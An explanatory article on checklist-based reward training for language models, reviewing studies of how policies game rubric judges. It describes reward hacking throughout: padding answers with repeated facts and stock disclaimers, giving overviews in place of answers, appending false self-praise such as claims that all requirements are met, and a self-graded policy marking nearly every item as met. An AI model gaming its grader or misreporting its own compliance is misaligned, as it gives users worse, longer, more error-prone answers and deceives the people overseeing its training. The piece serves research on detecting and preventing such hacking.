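Answer B meets three of four items, so Δ = 0.75. If the judge is right 90% of the time on each item, the left side is 0.55. The checklist is guaranteed to be at least as accurate only if a judge giving a single verdict would catch B's padding less than 45% of the time. If the list had 20 items and B failed only the one prohibiting irrelevant content, the threshold would fall to about 25%, because each failed item lowers the score less on a longer list. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes that strict pass/fail scoring is ideal. A scores higher than B in both cases.

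Dash and colleagues conclude that the items have to describe real requirements and the judge has to reject failures often enough. Their own training raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. They also let a policy grade itself without safeguards, and it learned to mark almost every item as met. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while its reward rose. RLCF avoids that failure by using a separate judge that doesn't change during training.

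### What it assumes about the list

The ceiling on a checklist score stops padding only after an answer has met every item. Until then, adding text may raise the expected score, especially because the policy sees only the request and has to guess what the checklist contains. Suppose a checklist has five equally weighted items, one of which penalizes irrelevant text, and an answer has missed one of the other four. If an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting the missed item and a 20% chance of failing the irrelevance item, it gains 0.06 and loses 0.04 on average. Adding it therefore raises the expected score by 0.02, even though the paragraph will usually contribute nothing.

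The checklist also has to match what the reader needs. If it omits something important, the policy isn't rewarded for providing it, and any unimportant item rewards text that the reader could do without. A checklist with an item for every detail that might interest somebody would still have a maximum reward, but only very long answers would reach it.

RLCF's ceiling is also less firm than it would be with a yes/no count, because the judge scores each item from 0 to 100. In the scoring instructions' example about vegan substitutes for meat, the item concerns factual detail. An answer with one interesting fact about mushrooms gets 75, and one with several gets 100, so more detail can raise the score of an answer that is already plainly acceptable. In another sample, the user wanted a sentence containing the word "dense", and the judge gave 97.3 and 96.6 to two sentences that did this about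 equally well. Keeping only the pairs that differ most removes many such near-ties from DPO training. GRPO would amplify these small score differences if nothing else distinguished the answers in a group.

### Overviews in place of answers

In their first experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that models trained to satisfy the checklist sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which is a form of reward hacking.

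One request in the paper's appendix shows how this could earn a good score. It asks for a 16-week history course with weekly objectives, assignments, two mid-term exams, a final exam and grading criteria. One item on its checklist is whether the response specifies the two mid-terms and the final. A response could meet that item by saying that the course "sets clear weekly objectives and includes two mid-term exams and a final, with detailed grading criteria", without giving the teacher a course to teach. Such a response can be short, so this isn't always padding, but as with padding, the model earns reward for text that looks helpful and does little for the reader.

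The researchers responded by adding one "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires a response to address the request directly "without excessive or off-topic information" and to match the context in tone, for example by being formal or friendly. They took the idea partly from Sun and colleagues, who faced a similar problem in 2023 and added three fixed instructions to their reward model.

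This puts an absence criterion on every list, as the argument for resistance requires. But the researchers wanted each item to cover one thing, and this one covers both relevance and tone, so a padded answer in the right tone might still earn a middling score. It also targets padding more directly than it targets overviews, which can be short and on topic.

How much the requirement counts depends on the rest of the list. If the dyspraxia checklist didn't already include it, adding it would bring the total weight to 520, and the requirement would account for 19%. Suppose a padded answer describes the same two effects of dyspraxia twice in different words. The judge mistakes the repetition for broader coverage and raises the score for "multiple ways" from 60 to 95, but lowers the universal requirement from 95 to 80. Together, these changes raise the total by

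(35 × 80 − 15 × 100) / 520 = 2.5 points

If the judge also takes 15 points off each of the items about irrelevance and conciseness, the total falls by 1.8 points instead. Padding lowers the total on this list because three items count against it. On a list with only the universal requirement, the same misjudgement could let padding raise the total.

The scoring instructions also mention off-topic text for every item, not only for the universal requirement. They begin with three general questions, one of which is whether the response avoids excessive or off-topic information. But they end with an instruction to focus on the item and "ignore other aspects of response quality not implied by the question". A judge could reasonably follow either instruction when grading a padded answer on an unrelated item.

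Viswanathan and colleagues don't report how often the overviews appeared or how much the universal requirement reduced them. They also didn't measure padding, and neither the main text nor the appendices give the length of any model's answers. The paper therefore offers an argument that checklists should resist padding, and a remedy for one kind of reward hacking, but no direct evidence that the trained model pads less.

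### What RLCF improved

The researchers trained the same policy with DPO on preferences from several sources. Two were reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM. A third used the 72-billion-parameter judge to rate every answer on four fixed qualities, as in UltraFeedback. A fourth used the same judge to give each answer one overall score, with nearly the same instructions as RLCF but no checklist.

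| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Four fixed ratings | 69.1 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| One overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

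The FollowBench column gives the hard satisfaction rate, the share of answers that meet every constraint in a request. The AlpacaEval column gives win rates with length held equal. The FollowBench figure for the four fixed ratings is doubtful, because the scores for the five difficulty levels it summarises average 70.1.

Checklists were the only source of preferences that improved on the starting model on all five benchmarks, though the gain on IFEval was only 0.1 points by this strict measure. The comparison with the single overall score is the most informative because both used the same judge. Training on the judge's preferences without a checklist made the model worse on every benchmark in the table, so the gains came from the checklist and not just from having a larger model do the grading.

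On FollowBench, the satisfaction rate improved most for requests that limit what the answer should cover, rising from 60.0% to 66.4%. One such request is to explain how US economic data might affect interest rates, taking inflation into account. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists teach the model to attend to the whole request.

Skywork's reward model did better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. These two benchmarks compare whole answers to everyday requests, while the other three count how many separate requirements an answer meets. RLCF therefore had its biggest advantage on tests that resemble its own reward.

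Comparing the plain and corrected scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also gives an indirect clue about length. Arena-Hard's correction is for style, which includes length.

| | AlpacaEval, plain | AlpacaEval, length equal | Arena-Hard, plain | Arena-Hard, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| Skywork | 44.8 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| Checklists | 36.2 | 37.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 |

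With length held equal, Skywork's gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 11.3 points to 5.3, and the checklists' gain shrinks from 2.7 to 0.9, which could be chance. This suggests that both kinds of training made answers longer, especially Skywork's. But on Arena-Hard, both gains grow after the correction, from 3.8 points to 7.5 for Skywork and from 3.3 to 5.6 for checklists. The two benchmarks therefore suggest opposite effects on length, and word counts would have been more useful than either.

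Checklists did worse than Skywork's reward model on RewardBench, which tests how often a method picks the better of two existing answers. They were right on 80.7% of difficult chat pairs, compared with 89.9% for Skywork and 76.8% for ArmoRM, and on 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. The checklists in this test were probably weaker than those in training, because the model that wrote them had no sample answers to work from. RewardBench accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a reward works in training, as ArmoRM's mixed results in the first table show.

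RLCF helped less when the researchers applied it to the base Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The model's Arena-Hard score stayed about the same, at 19.4 against 19.6. Its FollowBench score rose from 38.8% to 51.7%, but training it to imitate answers from WildChat gave 55.8%. In the conference version, the researchers report that RLCF also improved two other instruction-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

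### Rubrics as Rewards

RLCF is a mild test of whether checklists resist padding because it uses DPO, so the policy can't learn by trying out longer answers as it could with PPO or GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues left training with methods like those to future work.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on checklists with GRPO. They chose checklists partly because reward models tend to learn superficial features such as length. They prepared about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, and OpenAI models wrote a checklist for each, usually with the help of a reference answer. The checklists averaged 7.5 items in four categories, which had fixed weights in training: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against its checklist.

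Gunjal and colleagues turned the grades into a reward in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met, as in the example of A and B. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, which complicates the argument that checklists prevent padding. Although the checklist guides the judge, a single rating can still reward text outside the list, because the judge can be swayed by an answer that merely looks thorough.

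The researchers tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. For the results below, they trained on 3,500 of them and tested on another 1,000. All the checklist rewards are implicit.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One rating, no checklist | 23.9% |
| One rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
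| Checklist written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by physicians | 34.8% |

The checklist helped, but much of the gain came from the reference answer, similar to the result in Lin's exam study. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so any bias toward long or thorough-looking text would have raised both sets of scores. Scores on multiple-choice science questions, where padding can't earn marks, also improved, by up to 7% relative to training on a single rating.

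Many of the pitfall items may encourage padding rather than prevent it. The instructions for writing checklists define pitfalls as common mistakes or omissions, and each has to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In the paper's medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and the pitfall is failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too quickly. An answer avoids this pitfall by adding a warning. The warning may well be worth having, but in practice the item rewards the presence of extra content. The lists can include an item for conciseness "if brevity is valued", but it is optional and has less than a third of the weight of an essential item.

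The same example shows how a checklist can require padding. One item requires the answer to include the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate level in the explanation. The user has already supplied all four numbers, and the dose formula needs only the weight. Repeating the other three counts as padding under the deletion test if the reader has no use for them, yet the item is worth 13% of the reward under the explicit version. No item penalises irrelevant text.

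The score on HealthBench was 37.2% with or without the pitfall items. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a language model to predict the mistakes a policy will make. They also tried using the same four-item list for every question. One item required the answer to be concise and free of repetition. This list did worse than lists written for each question because it left out the requirements specific to each question.

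*Rubrics as Rewards* doesn't report answer lengths either. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which also trained models on medical checklists, reports that answers averaged 364 tokens after training with its own checklists and 425 with human-written ones, compared with 683 for the original model. The researchers caution, though, that short answers can still exploit a judge. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers nearly tripled in length during training.

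## Medical and science models that learned to pad for the checklist

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published the experiments in which answers nearly tripled in length. Their paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examines how much of a rising checklist score comes from better answers. They found that the judge sometimes credited answers with content they didn't have. The checklist also rewarded additions and hardly penalised the harm they did to the rest of the answer, so scores could rise even when the judge made no mistakes. A better judge greatly reduced the false credit, but answers still became much longer, and judges working without the checklist still preferred the untrained model.

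### One policy and two training judges

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model in the main RLCF experiments, drawing 16 answers of up to 2,000 tokens to each question. They used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. The checklists came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models, and averaged about 26 items in a sample of 500 questions.

The judge gives each item a verdict g, which is 1 if the item's description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. With w for an item's weight,

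reward = [sum of w × g over items with positive weight + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over items with negative weight] / sum of |w| over all items

An item with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer earns that weight by avoiding the fault. All the weights in this data were positive, so the reward was the weighted share of items met. Some items still covered faults, with wording such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

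Each subject had two training runs that differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results but never supplied the training reward. The table compares the training judges' verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the reference judges' majority verdicts.

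| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Items wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Items wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

These error rates understate what can happen in training, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge credits. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at the items that the training judge had just started to credit:

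exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited items

Suppose the training judge credits ten equally weighted items that it hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. If all three reference judges reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. An item that only two of the three reject doesn't count as exploitation, which keeps the estimate conservative.

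With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The increase with the weak judge was similar for larger policies. When the researchers used that judge to train 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the medical questions, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

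The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the final reward was undeserved. Once a policy runs out of real improvements, a high share of its new credits will be mistakes. The rewards are better evidence that the medical policy stopped improving. Its reward from the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. Its HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and had fallen to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%.

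The researchers also proposed a warning sign that needs no reference judges, called the self-internalization gap. It measures how much less probability the policy assigns to checklist-guided answers when it is given only the question than when it is also given the checklist. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' reward, even though the training reward was still rising at that point with the weak judge.

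The 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit fall into three kinds of error. One medical checklist item requires an answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table gives invented examples of sentences a judge might wrongly accept for this item.

| Error | Share of wrong credits | Sentence wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound item | 36.0% | "Plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy." |
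| Filling in what the answer left unsaid | 34.6% | "Haemoglobin often falls in pregnancy even when iron levels are normal." |
| Accepting the right topic or a related idea | 29.4% | "Pregnancy causes many changes in the blood." |

The sentence about plasma leaves out the dilution. The one about haemoglobin describes something that dilution would explain, but the judge has to supply the explanation. The last sentence makes no claim about plasma or red cells.

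A language model sorted these errors, so the shares are approximate. The weak judge made about seven times as many as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. It had trouble with compound items even though the grading instructions already told judges to reject an item if any required part was missing.

All three errors increase the reward for padding, because a sentence that merely touches on a subject is easy to write and may earn credit for a whole item. The answer lengths fit this explanation. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. In science, they grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times.

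### Higher scores and worse answers

The strong judge gave far less false credit, so the medical run that used it was a better test of the checklists themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference judges compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Their preference reversed this way on 304 of the 432 questions where neither comparison was a tie.

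In the comparison without a checklist, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. The changes were calculated from unrounded averages.

| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
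| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the correctness scale, a 5 means one or two minor errors and a 3 means three or four wrong claims, so the fall to 4.00 matters in a medical answer. Completeness did improve. A 4 on that scale means that an answer covers about half of the relevant topics, and the trained model covered noticeably more than that. But the judges didn't think the extra coverage made up for the harm to the rest of the answer.

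Science answers declined less. With the strong judge, their overall quality fell by 0.31 points, and the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons without a checklist. With the weak judge, overall quality fell more in both subjects, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the medical experiment with the same starting model and checklists but a newer training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4, comparing answers under the same instructions as before, preferred the trained model only 3.1% of the time. Answers grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195, probably close to the maximum the 2,000-token limit allowed.

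One of these answers shows the padding clearly. The user had had a cough all winter, and it had come back in hot, rainy weather. They asked whether allergies could cause it and whether there was a medicine for it. The trained model explained how allergies cause coughing, listed some medicines and signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen. It then added a list of emergency symptoms and signed off again. It started over under the heading "Detailed Information", signed off a third time, and began a section of "Detailed Medication Guidance". By the end it had recommended the same three antihistamines four times.

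The later passes also added montelukast (another allergy drug) and HEPA air filters, either of which could have met a checklist item that the first pass missed. GRPO rewards the answer as a whole, so when a second pass meets one or two new items, everything it repeats also becomes more likely.

### What the checklists rewarded

To explain why the checklist and the overall ratings disagreed, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 items in their sample by what each one checks. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria made up 8.6%, and 1.1% fitted neither group. The last column of the table shows each category's approximate contribution to the increase in the checklist score, calculated as its weight times its change.

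| What the item checks | Weight | Met before training | Met after training | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| Lists several things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
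| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
| Avoids some other fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

The policy improved most on the items that are easiest to meet with a stock sentence. Safety disclaimers accounted for only 8.4% of the weight but more than a fifth of the total gain. One such item requires an answer to advise the user "to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action", which a model can append to almost any answer. By comparison, the policy lost only 0.3 points for breaking more of the rules about what to leave out.

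Presence criteria don't necessarily reward padding. Nearly half of the gain came from stating specific facts, and some of those facts were probably what the user needed. But the checklist gives a fact the same credit whether it directly answers the question or appears in the fourth section of an answer that needed only one section.

Padding can win even with a perfect judge. Suppose a hypothetical checklist has ten equally weighted items, where nine have the form "mentions X" and the tenth requires that the answer contain no irrelevant text. Answer A covers three of the nine subjects and stays relevant, so it scores four. Answer B mentions everything loosely connected with the question, so it meets six of the nine but fails the tenth, and scores six.

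| | "Mentions X" items met | No irrelevant text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 of 9 | met | 0.4 |
| Answer B | 6 of 9 | failed | 0.6 |

B wins by 0.2. In the earlier four-item example, where neither answer had anything else to gain, the item against irrelevant text decided the result. Here, A has six items left to gain, and that item can offset only one of them. For A to win, the item against irrelevant text would have to weigh more than three times as much as each of the others, or over a quarter of the whole list. In RubricHub's medical lists, all the absence criteria together made up about a third of that share.

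The medical policy still had many checklist items to gain. The reference judges gave the untrained model 0.25, but 0.75 when it was shown the checklist before answering. So it could already write most of what the items required, and its difficulty was mainly in predicting which facts and warnings the checklist would include.

### More claims and more false ones

In the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 questions at eight points during training and found that both the total number of claims and the number of false claims rose.

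They then calculated how closely these changes followed the share of checklist items met. They compared each question only with itself at other points in training. Hard questions tend to produce both low checklist scores and many errors, so comparing different questions would hide the pattern.

| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | +0.53 | −0.01 |
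| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

The near-zero figure for the share of false claims suggests that, as the policy met more presence criteria, its answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. That is still worse for the reader. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and an answer with 50 has five.

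Added text can also introduce an error into an answer that was already right. In one of Ryu and colleagues' science examples, the trained model correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as 2π. It then added a verification step in which it wrongly stated that the force was conservative. That would make the work zero, but the model kept its answer of 2π. GPT-5.4 marked the whole step as unnecessary.

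### Whether the missing penalties are to blame

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Checklist scores, length and the number of claims all rose during training, so they would be correlated even if none of them caused the others.

On HealthBench's questions, the same trained model's answers grew only from 2,067 characters to 3,444, and their overall quality, judged without a checklist, fell by just 0.24 points. The researchers link these smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced checklists, in which absence criteria hold 22.5% of the weight. But the model had trained on RubricHub's checklists, and the judges in this comparison saw no checklist, so the balance of HealthBench's checklists can't have affected either result. The difference more likely comes from the questions.

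*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a test of cause and effect. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, making one kind of change at a time, and measured the effect on the checklist reward on a 100-point scale.

| Change to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 |
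| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

These rewards favoured padding even before training. An answer that lost its most important advice but named one extra item could still score more than six points higher. In science, naming an item earned nothing, but adding unrequested material still raised the score by 10.8 points.

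Length also raises checklist scores when nobody trains for it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to clinical cases, and both scored higher as their answers grew. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer was 506 characters when concise and 1,905 when detailed. Some benchmarks now correct for length. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), HealthBench Professional deducts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. An answer of 5,778 characters would therefore lose about 11 points.

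It is less certain exactly what is wrong with the checklists. Too little weight on absence criteria may not be the whole problem. When Ryu and colleagues had a language model increase those weights, the trained model's win rate rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and its answers were almost as long as before. Adding two general items, which required every part of the answer to be necessary and correct, gave a win rate of 4.3%. (RLCF's universal requirement is a similar item.) But the added weight may have been too small. In the ten-item example, it would be too small unless the last item counted more than three times as much as the others.

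*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up items one by one, which lets a policy make up for missing the crucial item by meeting several easy ones. When the researchers kept every item's wording but gave credit only for meeting whole groups of items, the policy lost about a third less on separate criteria written by physicians. The two explanations are compatible. In the ten-item example, B wins both because the only penalty is small and because three extra mentions can outweigh it.

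### How much depends on the judges

The reference judges are language models and may have biases. They scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement with medical and science experts' verdicts on individual items, where 100 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, so it did as well as the reference judges on this test. Some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the reference judges rejected may therefore have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

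No experts checked the comparison made without a checklist. Its instructions told the judges to give low marks for repetition and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. More neutral instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. But the judges also gave the trained model lower marks for correctness and relevance, which most users would care about whatever length they prefer.

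Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of model, subject and judge only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected their results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly addresses this concern for medicine by training Qwen3-4B three times. The model's medical answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", one trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which is that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in verbose text.

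The same researchers had two models compare answers in four kinds of task without using a checklist. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped.

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

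The judges reached opposite conclusions about science, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro did detect the padding. When the researchers asked it separately whether an answer contained only helpful material and no repetition, it passed at most 1% of the trained model's answers that it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It gave more weight to completeness when choosing between whole answers. On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

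## Text written to impress the grader

The medical and science models padded their answers with extra facts, warnings and repetition. Policies also learn to add remarks about the answer itself, such as "this response meets all your requirements". Such a remark is padding under the deletion test, because the user loses nothing if it is removed. Unlike an extra fact, which may meet a checklist item, the remark earns reward only if the judge treats its claim as evidence. Self-praise also differs from flattery, which praises the user.

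### A reward model that follows written principles

Researchers encountered self-praise before checklists became common. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model that takes a list of principles as input, along with the prompt and the answer. One principle might be that answers should be concise, and another that the model should admit what it doesn't know. Developers can change which answers score highly by editing the list, without collecting new human preferences.

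A chat model produced the reward model's training data by writing two answers to each prompt and comparing them on one principle at a time. For each training example, the researchers drew several principles at random and reversed some of them. They labelled as better the answer that won on the principle where the two differed most. In the paper's example, answer A scores 2 for conciseness, 3 for ethics and 6 for specificity, and answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. If the ethics principle is reversed, A wins by two points on ethics and by one on each of the others, so A is labelled better. The reversed principles taught the reward model to follow prohibitions as well as requests.

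Sun and colleagues used PPO with this reward model to train Dromedary-2, a chat model based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The reward model received three principles per prompt, drawn at random from a list of 14. In preliminary experiments, the policy found three ways to exploit it:

- It gave high-level advice instead of a concrete solution.
- It praised its own answer.
- It taught more than the user had asked for, for example by following the solution to a maths problem with a similar worked example.

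The researchers wrote one extra principle against each habit, and RLCF's universal requirement was later based on this idea. The principle against self-praise was "The AI should avoid commenting its own response".

To test them, Sun and colleagues took pairs of answers people had already compared and added a short passage of praise. The passage began "This response perfectly engages with the instruction" and called the answer helpful, accurate, safe and detailed. Judging by the results, they added it to the answer people had rejected. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with people.

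| Scorer | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that reads no principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Reward model with helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Reward model with safety principles | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| Reward model with the added prohibitions | 69.8% | 89.8% |
| Chat model asked which answer is more helpful | 68.4% | 20.0% |

When the reward model read the helpfulness principles, a few sentences of praise made it choose the worse answer in about five pairs out of six. The reward model that read no principles made this mistake much less often. The praise reads like a list of principles the answer has met, so a model trained to look for those qualities may be more likely to credit the answer with them.

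A scorer that ignored the praise would have stayed at around 70%, so the 89.8% shows that the prohibitions made self-praise lower an answer's score instead of raising it. It doesn't show that the reward model became a better judge, because if only rejected answers contained praise, a scorer could get every pair right by spotting the praise and ignoring everything else. The prohibitions also lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by about two points.

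The last row matters because developers still let models grade their own answers. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, describes reinforcement learning with self-critique. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), one copy of the model used three sets of criteria to score pairs of answers from another copy. A newer model may be harder to fool than Dromedary-2 was, but a policy that grades itself misses the same flaws when grading as when writing.

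Sun and colleagues call the three additions "markedly effective", but they don't report how often the policy praised itself before and after. Other parts of the reward encouraged padding. On general questions, the researchers added a length bonus of

5 × (tokens / 1,024)

because users and well-trained assistants seemed to prefer longer answers. Every extra 100 tokens was therefore worth about 0.49 points. On reasoning questions they used −2 instead of 5, which made length a cost. The 14 principles also asked for "extensive and relevant details" on information-seeking tasks, and none of them asked for concise answers, although the list used to train the reward model had included one that did.

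One of the paper's sample questions is what superposition is in quantum physics and how it relates to entanglement. Before PPO, the model answered in two paragraphs. After PPO, it wrote four numbered sections, including one on applications in computing and cryptography, and added a summary. The longer answer didn't include self-praise, but the applications section was padding because the question was only about the two concepts.

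### Two extra items on every checklist

Self-praise appeared again when researchers began training models on checklists. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with expert-written criteria. It also described training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions. One fine-tuned copy of Maverick wrote a checklist for each training prompt, and another graded the answers. The reward was 1 if an answer met every item and 0 otherwise.

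In early runs, the policy added statements such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" In response, the researchers added two items to every checklist. The first is whether the response is clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The second is whether the response is complete, which penalizes answers cut off by the length limit.

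These items affect the all-or-nothing reward far more than they would affect a weighted average. In the earlier ten-item example, the padded answer B would no longer beat answer A, because both would earn 0. Even an answer that met the other nine items would earn 0 if it failed the item against irrelevant text.

This works best when a policy can realistically meet the whole list. Most items in instruction-following checklists come directly from the user's request, so the policy has the requirements in its prompt. On the long medical checklists in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the untrained model's answers would have earned 0, so GRPO would have had little to learn from.

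Maverick's score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1% with the all-or-nothing reward, but only to 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. AdvancedIF also counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, which gives the all-or-nothing reward an advantage on this test.

According to He and colleagues, the two items fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is a comparison of sample answers, and they don't report how often self-evaluation appeared. One prompt asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained with the two items wrote five jokes and stopped. The policy trained without them followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, then added a paragraph on how well the whole set complied. It revised one joke, repeated the set, repeated it again as a "final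 response", and began a fourth copy.

Its paragraph on compliance also falsely claimed that about half of the jokes discussed fruit and vegetables, when four of the five did. In the clean answer, all five did. The extra items seem to have removed the false claim without making the policy better at following that instruction.

In a second example, the policy had to write a party invitation in the voice of a dragon, with only five exclamation points. When an ordinary copy of Maverick was the judge, the policy learned to finish the invitation, discuss how many exclamation points it had used, and rewrite the invitation several times. With the fine-tuned judge, the policy wrote a single invitation but used ten exclamation points.

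Fine-tuning made the judge more reliable. Its agreement with human graders on individual items, measured by an F1 score where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723.

The paper reports no side effects from the two items, but the first could cause a problem when users ask a model to check its own work. If the teacher had wanted to know how each joke met the requirements, the notes would have been part of the answer, and a judge that applied the first item strictly would have given the answer no reward.

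### Making the judge quote the answer

A rule against self-praise still depends on the judge recognising self-praise. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the researchers instead searched training answers for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance with the checklist, then had Qwen3-32B grade those answers again with instructions not to reward such claims alone. In their final evaluation, the judge also had to quote supporting text for each item about content, and the researchers checked the quoted lines.

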